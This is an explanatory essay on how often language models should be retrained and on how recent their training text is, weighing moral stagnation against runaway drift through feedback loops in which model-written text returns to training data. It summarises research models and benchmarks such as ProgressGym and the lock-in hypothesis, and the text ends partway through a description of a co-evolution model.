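# How often to retrain language models, and on how recent text: moral stagnation and runaway drift

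## How a model's stances are dated and how its text returns to training data

A large language model learns from text that people wrote before a certain date, then answers questions for months or years afterward. If public opinion changes during that time, the model's answers become outdated. Developers fix this by training new models on newer text. But some of that text now comes from older models, or from people who have been talking to them, so a new model may pick up the older models' views along with the changes in public opinion.

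Same-sex marriage in the United States is a good example because opinion moved far and pollsters tracked it. In Gallup's polls, a little under 40% of Americans supported legal recognition in 2005, and about 60% did in 2015. For simplicity, we can treat this as a rise from 40% to 60%, or two points a year, and suppose that today's models had existed at the time. We can then measure a model's *stance* as the share of its answers in favour when it is asked the question many times in different wordings.

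Take a *frozen model*, one that stays in use without further training. If its answers matched public opinion in 2005, it is 40% in favour that year and 40% in favour in 2015, by which time it is twenty points behind. Now take a model that the developer replaces every year, each time with text that ends six months before release. On release day the newest text is half a year old, and on the day of replacement it is a year and a half old. At two points a year, the model trails the public by one to three points throughout and answers at 57% to 59% in 2015. (This is generous, since it assumes that a model matches opinion on the last day of its text. Real training text reaches back decades.)

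So far, yearly retraining is clearly better. But by the third or fourth replacement, some of the new text would come from people who had asked the earlier models what to think about marriage or had them write op-eds about it, so the 57% would partly reflect what those models had said.

### Where a stance comes from

Training has two broad parts. In *pretraining*, the first and largest, the developer collects a very large body of text (the corpus) and has the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers, called weights. If sentences about marriage in the corpus mostly continue one way, the model becomes more likely to continue them that way, and so it acquires a stance on marriage without anyone entering one at this stage.

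*Post-training* covers the later stages of training, in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, ratings of which answer is better, or written rules. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub that its model Claude Opus 5.5 was pretrained on large and varied datasets and then underwent substantial post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The stances a user sees therefore depend on both stages, and post-training can soften, reverse or hide what pretraining produced.

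Standing instructions also affect how a trained model answers. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when answering political requests, using another Claude model as the grader. It did so 41.4% of the time with no added instructions and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where it is instructed to engage even-handedly. The weights were the same in both settings, so anyone measuring a model's stance has to specify the product as well as the model.

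The *data cutoff* is the date after which no text enters the pretraining corpus. Many current models can search the web for newer facts. A model with a 2023 cutoff can look up a court ruling from 2026, but the search does not necessarily update the moral lean of its answer.

### Release dates, retraining, text age and service life

"Up to date" can refer to at least four quantities that can differ widely for the same model, though people often talk about them as if they were one.

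One is how often new versions come out. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on 17 November, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained tracker. That makes six launches of general-purpose models in under five months.

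Outsiders mostly have to guess from cutoffs how often a developer redoes pretraining, and it would be wrong to infer that OpenAI does so every month. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in what seems to be the row for knowledge cutoffs, though the launches were spread over the autumn. A shared cutoff suggests that several versions came from one round of pretraining, but a developer could also have run pretraining again on the same text.

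The *retraining cadence*, or how often a model trained on newer text replaces the one in use, is what matters for stances. Anthropic's lists since 2023 contain nine different cutoffs, from August 2023 to June 2026, a little over four months apart on average. This average is rough because the company uses two kinds of date. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on public information through July 2025 but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff.

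A model's training cutoff is the date of the youngest text in its corpus, but the average text may be many years older. Developers can lower the average age with *recency weighting*, which means giving recent text a larger share of training than its share of the corpus. Two models with the same cutoff could therefore, in principle, have learned from text of quite different average age. How much this affects their stances is an empirical question.

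The last factor is service life, which is how long an old model stays in use after a newer one exists. Developers publish a good deal about this. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*, and says in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* that it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

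The table lists these dates for some old and some current models as of the start of December 2026. Except for GPT-4, the end dates and cutoffs come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, including OpenAI's *GPT-4o* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For GPT-4, the cutoff is from the trade publication TechTarget and the end date is from endoflife.date, as are the release dates of the three oldest OpenAI models. For Claude models before 2026, the release month comes from the model's identifier. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

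| Model | Data cutoff | Released | Leaves the developer's API | Age of newest text by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 5 years 1 month |
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 years 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 1 year 4 months |
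| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 1 year 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | no date announced | open |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | not before 22 September 2027 | at least 1 year 3 months |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | no date in the tracker | August 2025 | does not apply | no limit |

(An API is the interface through which other companies build a model into their own products.)

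In GPT-4's last week of use, its newest training text was five years old, although OpenAI had launched dozens of newer models. For the Claude models from 2025, that age is under a year and a half.

These dates allow a rough calculation of the *mean age of a stance*, the average time between the writing of the text behind a stance and the moment a user meets that stance. It is the sum of the text's age at the cutoff, the wait from cutoff to release, and the time from release to the conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the wait was about three months and the service life is about fourteen months, so the last two parts come to ten months, assuming even use throughout. On the same assumption, they come to more than three years for GPT-4, but the assumption is surely wrong there because most people stopped using GPT-4 long before the end of its service life. For both models, the text's age at the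 cutoff must be added to these figures and may well be the largest of the three parts.

A model can also stay in use after its official end date. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stay in the API, where it has almost another year. The company had dropped it once before, then restored it after some paying users objected. Some customers can also arrange dedicated capacity that outlasts a shutdown, and Amazon's cloud service sets its own schedule: AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* promises that model until at least 8 September 2027. Businesses often want this stability. OpenAI offers snapshots, which lock in one version to keep its behaviour consistent, as well as an alias called "chat-latest", which it regularly switches to a different model. Two apps from the same supplier can therefore run models that are years apart without their users knowing. Anthropic hopes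 to make its past models publicly available again someday, which researchers would welcome, and which would put some old stances back into circulation.

Nobody can recall an *open-weight model*, because the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Even if OpenAI stopped supporting them, each downloaded copy would keep the stances it had at release for as long as someone ran it. An owner can train a copy further, but no one can make all the owners do so, and any policy on how often to retrain has to allow for copies that are never updated.

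### How a model's text gets into the next corpus

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a newspaper piece on assisted dying. The model's draft has a stance, perhaps only in which considerations it lists as obvious and which it leaves out.

The user then publishes a piece, which might be the draft with a few changes or something they wrote alone after the conversation changed their mind. Both count as *influenced text*, which is text written by a model or by people whose wording or views a model has changed. Its opposite is *independent human text*, whose content would have been the same if the models had never existed. Because people can also write influenced text, a perfect detector of machine writing would still miss the newspaper piece if the user wrote it alone. How many pieces of each kind exist has to be measured.

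Some conversations with a model can return to training data more directly. Anthropic says that the training data for Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. If people give good ratings to answers that sound like the ones they are used to, the ratings also carry the older model's influence. Anthropic also lists synthetic data generated by other models, which is included deliberately and doesn't have to pass through the public first.

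Next, a developer gathers text for a new corpus, and the newspaper piece is available on the web. Developers clean what they collect; Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification, among other methods. Deduplication removes copies, but it would do little about ten thousand differently worded essays that share a stance because their writers consulted the same model. Identifying AI-written text by its style is also likely to get harder, since developers are working to make it less recognizable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises slides, spreadsheets and documents that "read less like AI".

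Finally, developers train the new model on the corpus, post-train it, and release it to users. If the stance on assisted dying survives post-training, the next person who wants help with an article gets that stance again, now from a model trained on somewhat more text that expresses it.

The loop also runs between companies. GPT-4 was available from March 2023 to October 2026, and all nine Anthropic cutoffs fall within that period. An essay someone wrote with GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 could be in the corpus of every Claude model since Claude 3. A developer that stops retraining is therefore still part of the loop, because its frozen model continues to supply text for other developers' future training corpora.

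### Stagnation and drift

Defining the two risks, moral stagnation and runaway drift, by their causes avoids assuming which moral views are correct. Otherwise, someone who thinks opinion on marriage was moving in the right direction will want to call any slowdown stagnation, while someone who thinks the opposite will call the movement itself drift.

*Moral stagnation* is a slowing or halt of moral change in a population because widely used models keep repeating older stances. *Drift* is a change in a population's stances that would not have happened without the models. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, climbed from 40% to 60%. If models that kept repeating 2005 stances had held it down to 45% in 2015, that would have been stagnation. If repeated retraining had moved it up to 75% or down to 30%, that would have been drift. A supporter and an opponent of same-sex marriage could agree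 on which had happened but disagree about whether it was good.

Drift is *runaway* when each round of retraining enlarges it, say from two points to four and then to seven. *Lock-in* is a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Either moral stagnation or runaway drift might end in lock-in.

Both definitions depend on cause, so a poll alone can't show whether either is met. They compare the actual population with one that never had the models, and no such population is available. A flat line in a poll isn't enough to show that models stalled opinion. For example, Gallup's figure for support for same-sex marriage levelled off at around 70% from 2021, but ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, so something else must have started the plateau.

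There are roughly four views on what developers should do. The first is to retrain often, since fresh text is the most direct remedy for a model whose stances are out of date. The second is to retrain cautiously, because each round takes in more text influenced by language models, and to keep an *anchor*, a source of stances that stays fixed between rounds, such as a dated corpus or a written specification. The third is to focus less on timing and more on protecting independent human text, so that there is something worth retraining on. The fourth is to focus on post-training instead, because the developer's choices there decide which stances users encounter.

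## The case for retraining often

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the argument for keeping models up to date in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), before ChatGPT was released. They observed that social movements change language, introducing new words and new ways of connecting events that earlier text lacks. A product that relies on a model trained on the older text will keep using the older framing after much of society has dropped it. They called this risk "value-lock".

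As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote or updated articles about earlier shootings. So two models with training cutoffs a few years apart could learn different accounts of the same past events.

Bender and colleagues doubted that retraining could solve the problem, because the computing costs alone would probably stop even large companies from fully retraining often enough. That doubt looks weaker given how often Anthropic's data cutoffs now move forward, though a new cutoff doesn't prove that the model was fully retrained. Bender and colleagues also considered *fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on a smaller set of text, but someone would have to choose that text carefully and check that the model's output reflected the new framing.

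Two of their other worries don't depend on cost. New framings can get lost in a large corpus, since a year of new writing is small next to everything older. And a movement that the press ignores leaves little text behind, however recent the cutoff. Filtering makes this worse. The makers of one large corpus threw out every web page that contained any of about 400 banned words, mostly related to sex, which removed pornography but probably also many pages by and for LGBTQ people. Running the same filter on this year's web would remove new pages like these too.

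### One model in millions of conversations

Outdated moral advice is a bigger problem in a chatbot than in an old book. The 1950s marriage manuals still in some libraries do little harm because each has a date on its title page, newer books nearby contradict it, and few people open it. A chatbot's answer usually carries no date, and the same model answers millions of people, so its old stances reach all of them at once. PromptRiskDB's *Bias and discrimination (value lock and outcome homogenization)*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, adds that many companies build their products on identical models. Someone who tries a second app for a second opinion may therefore be asking the same model again.

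We can estimate this effect roughly using same-sex marriage. Someone who discussed it with ten random Americans in 2015, when support was 60%, would have met six supporters on average. If three of those conversations were instead with a frozen 2005 model that expresses support 40% of the time, the average would fall to 5.4. That matches public support in 2012, so the views this person hears are three years out of date. If people move towards the views they hear, actual support also ends up lower than it would have been. If the developer replaced the model every year, the average would stay above 5.9.

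This gives a model's answer the same weight as a person's. The true weight could be higher if people think of the model as neutral, or close to zero if they only ask it about practical matters such as recipes.

A frozen model's training data contains hardly any text relevant to some questions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed set of values will fit badly with situations that AI systems create. For instance, the difference between human and AI-generated writing became a pressing ethical question only once millions of people were using AI to write. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a more speculative paper, makes the similar point that a system built in 2026 might not adequately consider digital sentience, which people may come to see as crucial by 2050.

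### How much an old model could slow people down

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, expresses the worry in equations. It studies personal assistants that gradually infer their user's values.

In the simplest version there is one user and one assistant. The user's values, V, move towards the values that suit current social conditions, E, at a learning rate w. They also move towards the assistant's picture of the user, M, with a strength α. The assistant's picture catches up with the user at a rate λ:

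change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

If conditions move at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing them by a constant distance. The paper's result, slightly rearranged, is:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With no assistant, α is zero and the lag is v / w. The paper's simulations use default settings of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1. At these settings, a user without an assistant trails by as much as conditions move in 20 steps, and a user with one trails by 40 steps. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 220 steps. If it updates ten times faster, the lag falls to 22 steps, which removes nearly all of the lag the assistant adds.

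The simulations also support frequent retraining. Tomašev and colleagues gave each of 1,000 simulated users an assistant, changed the social conditions suddenly, and counted the steps until the users' average wellbeing returned to 90% of its earlier level. Wellbeing in the model depends on how well users' values fit conditions. Recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, and faster updating greatly reduced the delay. In another run, users under strong influence got stuck with outdated values but kept using their assistants heavily, because use in the model depends on how well the assistant matches its user, and the assistants were outdated too.

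This setup differs somewhat from retraining, because a developer retrains one model for everybody, whereas each of these assistants follows one person. The equations still work if we read V as average public opinion, but λ then depends on more than how often the developer retrains. In this model, 1/λ is the average age of the assistant's information, so it is closely related to the mean age of a stance. A developer who retrains every four months on a corpus made up mostly of old text would still have a low λ.

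In the formula, halving α reduces the lag exactly as much as doubling λ, so a model that had less influence on people's values could safely be older. The formula also assumes that users learn directly about conditions, at a rate the assistant can't affect. If people mostly learned about society through the assistant, w would fall, and the lag would grow for a reason that faster updating might not fix.

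### ProgressGym's nine centuries

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used text and language models, neither of which appears in those equations. It is a test bed in which AI models have to keep up with historical changes in human values.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they continued pretraining the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had picked for being timeless and free of moral opinions. The resulting 18 historical models stand in for the people of each century.

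The test of a model's values has 5,104 questions, expanded from 1,868 in existing sources that include a standard questionnaire on moral foundations and another on worldviews. In one question, a student has missed a graded assignment, and the model can either accept the situation or falsely tell the professor that there was a family tragedy. The answers produce 19 numbers per model, covering things such as how strongly it avoids deceiving people, how much weight it gives to group loyalty, and how traditional or modern its worldview is. Cosine similarity measures how close two models are by comparing the proportions of their 19 numbers, and it equals 1 when the proportions match exactly. None of the numbers can be negative, so even models that disagree a good deal can score well above zero.

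There are three tasks, and a time step in each is one century.

- **Following.** The AI model sees how the current century's stand-in answers moral questions, and has to match its values. A perfect score is 8.
- **Predicting.** The AI model gets the same information, but the score favours closeness to later centuries. For each century in turn, the scoring counts the AI's best match with that century or any later one. Resembling the 21st century therefore counts every time, and resembling the 13th counts only once. A perfect score is 45.
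- **Co-evolving.** Influence now runs both ways. In each step, the software fine-tunes the human stand-in on the next century's answers, which represents ordinary moral change, and then on the AI's answers. The score, again out of 45, depends on how close the stand-in gets to later centuries. An AI that keeps repeating old values holds the stand-in back, which is moral stagnation in miniature.

Qiu and colleagues tried two families of algorithms. One family, *lifelong* algorithms, repeats ordinary post-training every century with that century's preferences, which is roughly what advocates of frequent retraining recommend. The iterative variant starts each round from the previous round's model, and the independent variant starts each round from the original model.

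*Extrapolative* algorithms forecast what people will prefer one or two centuries later and train the model on the forecast. The simpler one extends a straight line through the last two readings. The other extends a curve through the last three. (The paper's main formula and its appendix disagree by one order here, and this description follows the appendix.)

The choice matters a lot, as the marriage example shows. Suppose support was 40% in 2005, 60% in 2015 and 70% in 2025. A straight line through the last two readings gives 80% for 2035 and 90% for 2045. Because support grew more slowly after 2015, a quadratic curve through all three readings gives 70% for 2035 and 60% for 2045.

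Each algorithm ran with two standard post-training methods. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the main model to score well with it. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the main model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. The table gives the scores for the first two tasks.

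| Algorithm | Variant | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Predicting, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong | independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
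| Curve, two centuries ahead | independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

The very low RLHF scores usually come from models that repeated training had damaged so badly that they no longer answered properly. Those rounds count as zero, so a score of 0.58 mostly reflects a technical failure. The DPO columns are more useful. In them, the lifelong algorithm scored highest at following and, more surprisingly, at predicting, though by small margins.

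Forecasting did better in the co-evolving task. With DPO, the curve forecaster scored 38.96, the lifelong algorithm 36.65 and the straight-line forecaster 36.54. With RLHF, both forecasters failed to finish the task, but the lifelong algorithm reached 38.65, so the best forecaster beat the best follower by only 0.3 points out of 45. The paper's table has no error ranges, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

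Every row in the table is a way of updating the model, so we can't tell from the scores how much any of them improves on never updating. A frozen model might do fairly well, because the stand-ins for all nine centuries gave similar answers on some groups of questions, such as moral foundations.

That similarity could mean that basic morality is stable, as the paper suggests, or that the stand-ins aren't very historical. Llama 3 had already learned from a huge amount of modern text before it was trained on anything medieval. A modern model, Mistral-7B, also cleaned the historical text and translated old English into modern English. The large 13th-century model answers a question about God and the King by saying that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds like a modern encyclopedia describing the Middle Ages. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that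 the stand-ins have a limited ability to reflect historical trends and that the texts are mostly English. The mix of sources also changes from century to century, so some of the apparent change in values may come from differences in which kinds of documents survived.

Even if the stand-ins were perfect, nine steps of a century each would be little help in choosing between retraining every four months and every two years. The benchmark runs also used only the smaller models.

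### Whether a trend can show where values should go

Qiu and colleagues don't think retraining often is enough. They write that following current values "still tends to reinforce the status quo". In 2005, a perfectly up-to-date model would have answered in favour of same-sex marriage 40% of the time. Campaigners needed to persuade a majority that disagreed with them, but the model would have given the majority's answer more often than theirs.

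This doesn't show up in the lag formula, since a fully current personal assistant matches its own user and so doesn't pull them anywhere. A shared model matches the average, so it pulls anyone it influences towards the average, including the people who changed their minds early. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar effect in social influence, where moving towards one's neighbours cancels out random mistakes but also filters out diverse exploration.

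Someone who favours frequent retraining can accept all this and still claim that a fresh model won't hold opinion at 40% once the public has reached 60%. That is a more modest claim than saying fresh models promote moral progress.

Qiu and colleagues propose the forecasting described above to allow for progress as well. They argue that a model no longer holds people's values in place if its own values are the ones people would have reached without it. But values may not have been moving in the direction they should. The paper's main example of progress is the abolition of slavery, which we know about in hindsight. Someone in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous two centuries would have forecast more slavery, because the Atlantic slave trade had grown over that period.

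The paper says it makes no assumption about the direction of progress, but its scoring does. In the predicting and co-evolving tasks, being closer to a later century always counts as better, so a model that started with 21st-century values and never changed would get a perfect score at predicting. This is an odd result for a test meant to guard against models stuck in their own time, and it happens because the scoring treats the present as the end of the scale.

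Moral views can also reverse within months. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives the example of COVID-19 lockdowns, when many people came to see mass confinement as a moral necessity, though they had earlier found it unacceptable outside wartime or criminal punishment. A model frozen in 2019 would have missed this change, which counts in favour of retraining. But a forecast made in the spring of 2020 would have predicted ever stricter confinement, and a model trained on that forecast would have been too accepting of it.

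Forecasting can also amplify the influence of earlier models. A straight-line forecast one step ahead is twice the latest reading minus the one before, so if earlier models have pushed the latest reading up by two points, the forecast goes up by four. With the curve, a forecast two steps ahead goes up by twelve. The forecast is supposed to show what people would have thought without the models, but the preferences it starts from already reflect the models' influence. Training on such forecasts could produce the same runaway drift that critics fear from ordinary retraining. A developer would first have to remove the models' influence from the data, and nobody has shown how to do that.

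Forecasts also can't produce new concepts, because they extend the answers to questions that people are already asking. Qiu and colleagues admit that new concepts seem to have driven much of moral progress, and they suggest using AI to help with moral philosophy instead. Plain retraining has an advantage here, because people write about the new moral concepts they come up with, and the next corpus can include that writing.

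Later work has mostly accepted the premise that a model's values shouldn't stay fixed. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, name changes in human values as one of two core challenges in aligning AI. They sketch a method in which a very capable model breaks complex tasks into parts small enough for people to guide, but the method depends on the untested hypothesis that if the parts match human values, the whole will too. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups ProgressGym with other methods that try to respond to gradual changes in norms. One of these judges an AI by how satisfied the people affected are over a whole course of events, rather than by any single answer.

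Evidence from released models gives less support to the idea that newer models are more current. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive models from three families and found that their values moved closer together over time, most clearly from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5 in 2025. It attributes the narrowing to larger-scale pretraining and to the alignment that follows, which also shifted the models' values in different directions. If so, a new release can differ from the old one for reasons that have little to do with changes in public opinion, and replacing models often doesn't guarantee that they keep up with their society.

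## The case for retraining with caution

A retrained model learns what people think now, including whatever they picked up from the previous model. If people treat the new model's answer as an independent second opinion, they count some of their own earlier views twice. Similarly, if you told a friend that a restaurant had closed and a week later heard the same news from someone your friend had told, you would feel surer without having any new evidence.

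Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this can leave a whole population confident and wrong. The danger here comes from models that keep up with people, unlike in ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu also led. A mathematical model, a simulation and a study of real ChatGPT conversations support the argument to very different degrees.

### How a population counts its evidence twice

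The mathematical model has N agents (one AI and N − 1 users) that all try to estimate the same unknown number, μ. At each step, every user takes a measurement of μ that is right on average but includes random error. Each user has a private average of their own measurements and an aggregate belief that also includes the AI's reports. The AI combines the users' aggregate beliefs. Users don't talk to each other.

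By Bayes' theorem, each estimate should be weighted by its precision. All the measurements here are equally precise, so we can express confidence in a belief as the number of measurements it rests on. The AI discounts users' reports by multiplying each user's confidence by λ1, and each user discounts the AI's reports by multiplying its confidence by λ2. (These are unrelated to the λ in the lag formula above.) A value of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means accepting its confidence without any discount.

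If we leave out anything the AI measures for itself, which doesn't affect the threshold, the confidence levels change as follows:

AI's confidence next step = (N − 1) × λ1 × a user's confidence now

a user's confidence next step = their own measurements so far + λ2 × the AI's confidence now

Substituting one line into the other gives:

a user's confidence two steps on = their own measurements so far + (N − 1)λ1λ2 × their confidence now

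The last term counts evidence twice. All of the AI's confidence came from users, including this one, but the user adds it as if it were new evidence. This recycled evidence fades away over repeated trips around the loop when (N − 1)λ1λ2 is below 1, but grows exponentially when it is above 1, while real measurements still arrive one at a time.

With N = 101 and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the multiplier is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The table shows how confident each user becomes at trust levels around that threshold.

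| Trust in each direction | Multiplier | Confidence after 10 steps | Confidence after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 906 | 932,060 |

After 20 steps, the whole group has taken only 2,000 measurements, but at a trust of 0.2 each user is as confident as if they had seen more than 930,000. The earliest measurements carry the most weight because they have been around the loop most often. Those from the first two steps keep about three quarters of the total weight, however long the group continues.

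Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging on the true value is zero above the threshold and one at or below it. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private average, which must be a slip, because a private average contains only independent measurements and so converges on μ whatever the AI does. The proof tracks the error in the aggregate belief, and the theorem makes sense if we read it as being about that belief.

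Converging on a false value may do little harm if people's errors are independent. The first few rounds of measurements from 100 users then average out to something close to the truth, and the group gets stuck there, with a final error typically less than a tenth of the error in one person's single measurement. The loop does much more damage if early evidence misleads everybody in the same way and later evidence would have corrected the error.

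That is closer to how moral opinion changes. There may be no true value of μ for same-sex marriage, but we can treat people's experiences, such as a colleague coming out or a neighbour's wedding, as measurements. Suppose experiences in the first two steps point to 40% support and all later ones point to 60%. Without an AI, support would approach 60%. With the loop running at a trust of 0.2, the first two steps keep three quarters of the weight, so support stops at 45%. The AI causes this moral stagnation by learning from people at every step.

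Whether real models are above the threshold depends on how trust changes with the number of users. With 100 million users, a trust of one ten-thousandth in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. If a developer's training in effect averaged all users and counted them as one person, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier would be λ2. Lock-in would then require people to give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because the paper doesn't estimate either kind of trust for a real model.

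### What freezing does in this model

A frozen model learns nothing from its users, so λ1 is zero, and so is the multiplier. By the theorem, everyone's aggregate belief then converges on the true value.

In the marriage example, suppose the developer freezes the AI at step 2. Each user discounts its confidence from 20 to 4, so it counts as four extra measurements pointing to 40%. Users keep having experiences that point to 60%. Support reaches 55% after 20 steps and nearly 59% after 100, so the outdated model slows people down a little at first and eventually has almost no effect.

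This is the opposite of the result in the case for retraining often, where updating an assistant more slowly always made its user's values lag further behind. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about people. In the lag equations of Tomašev and colleagues, an old model pulls its user a fixed fraction of the way towards it at every step, however many times the user has heard the same answer. In the lock-in model, a frozen AI's answer has a fixed weight, and the user's own growing evidence eventually outweighs it. New social conditions also keep the same pull forever in the lag equations, while confident people in the lock-in model hardly respond to new evidence.

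A chatbot's influence seems to vary between users. Someone who asks it once about assisted dying might treat the answer as one opinion among many, but someone who drafts every essay with it sees the same framing each time. Experiments on persuasion and writing can help show which kind of influence is more common.

Even in the model most favourable to freezing, freezing works well only before the loop has built up much confidence. If the developer waits until step 20 to freeze the AI, each user gives its answer the weight of about 2.3 million measurements, and the user's own evidence would take over two million more steps to catch up.

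### Retraining every so often

In practice, developers retrain at intervals. An appendix to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* extends the theorem to trust that varies over time, but the extension doesn't cover occasional retraining. It requires trust to change only slightly from one step to the next, both kinds of trust to stay above some positive minimum, and the multiplier to stay above 1. With occasional retraining, λ1 is zero for months, jumps up when the developer retrains, and drops back to zero.

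We can still make a rough estimate from the original equations. Between retrainings, users add their evidence to the AI's fixed answer. At each retraining, their combined confidence passes into the new model and returns to them multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this factor is 4, ten retrainings multiply the earliest evidence by about a million. That takes 40 months if the developer retrains every four months, and 20 years if it retrains every two years.

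In this model, waiting longer to retrain delays lock-in but doesn't prevent it, because the threshold stays the same. It also lets people gather more evidence of their own before the loop starts, so the belief they get stuck with rests on more experience. But this assumes that each retraining gives users' text the same weight. A developer who waited two years would have far more influenced text to train on, which could raise λ1 and cancel some of the delay. To stop the loop, a developer would have to lower λ1, for example by giving influenced text less weight, or persuade users to trust the language model less.

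### When faster updating makes learning worse

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how quickly an AI updates. In its model, each person receives one private signal about an unknown quantity at the start. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with the AI's output. At each step, the AI keeps a share ρ of its previous output and takes the rest from people's current beliefs, so a ρ near 1 means slow updating.

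Economists had already studied this kind of averaging without an AI. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes Golub and Jackson's result that simple averaging gets a large group close to the truth as long as no member has too many connections. A chatbot that everyone consults may have too many connections to meet that condition.

Acemoglu and colleagues model a population split into a majority and a minority, each of which listens mostly to its own members. The developer chooses how much weight the training gives each group, but doesn't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Their main theorem is that if the AI updates faster than a critical speed, no range of training weights reliably brings people closer to the truth than having no AI, whereas some range does if it updates more slowly.

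Putting numbers into the formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two thirds of people are in the majority, and that two people are 50 times more likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. Ideally, the majority's signals would have 67% of the influence on what everyone ends up believing. Without an AI, they have 80%, because the groups are so separate. Now suppose there is an AI whose training weights match the groups' sizes, and that people in the minority give it half the weight when forming their beliefs, while people in the majority give it 1%. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), the majority's influence rises to 95%. With very slow updating (ρ = 0.999), it falls to 68%, close to the ideal.

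The fast AI does badly because the minority copy it while it copies everyone's current beliefs, which soon contain little of what the minority originally knew. The slow AI does well because it stays close to its first output, an average that fairly weights opinions no AI had influenced, and everyone gradually comes to agree with it.

The value of an anchor like this depends on the period it comes from. In the model, nobody learns anything new after the start and the truth never changes, so an old answer can't go out of date. In the marriage example, a very slow AI would lead everyone to a fair average of opinion in 2005 and keep them there. The theorem is a good reason not to feed recycled opinions back quickly, but developers can't use it to work out how slow is too slow for a society whose views are still changing.

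Acemoglu and colleagues also consider replacing the single AI with several specialised ones. Each AI learns about its topic only from the community with first-hand information on that topic, and that community relies on the AI more than others do. In their model, this improves learning on every topic, even with fast updating. This approach is harder to apply to moral questions, where people disagree about who has the relevant knowledge. For example, gay couples know more than others about what being unable to marry is like, but opponents of same-sex marriage wouldn't accept that this knowledge settles whether same-sex marriage should be allowed.

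### Human skill and data quality

People may also write worse training text if they let AI do more of their thinking. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, connect this with retraining in a model of three quantities: human cognitive capacity (H), data quality (Q) and the AI's capability (M). Without terms for outside help such as education and data curation, the equations are:

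change in H = a(1 − u) − buH

change in Q = cH − dαuM

change in M = eQ − fβαuM

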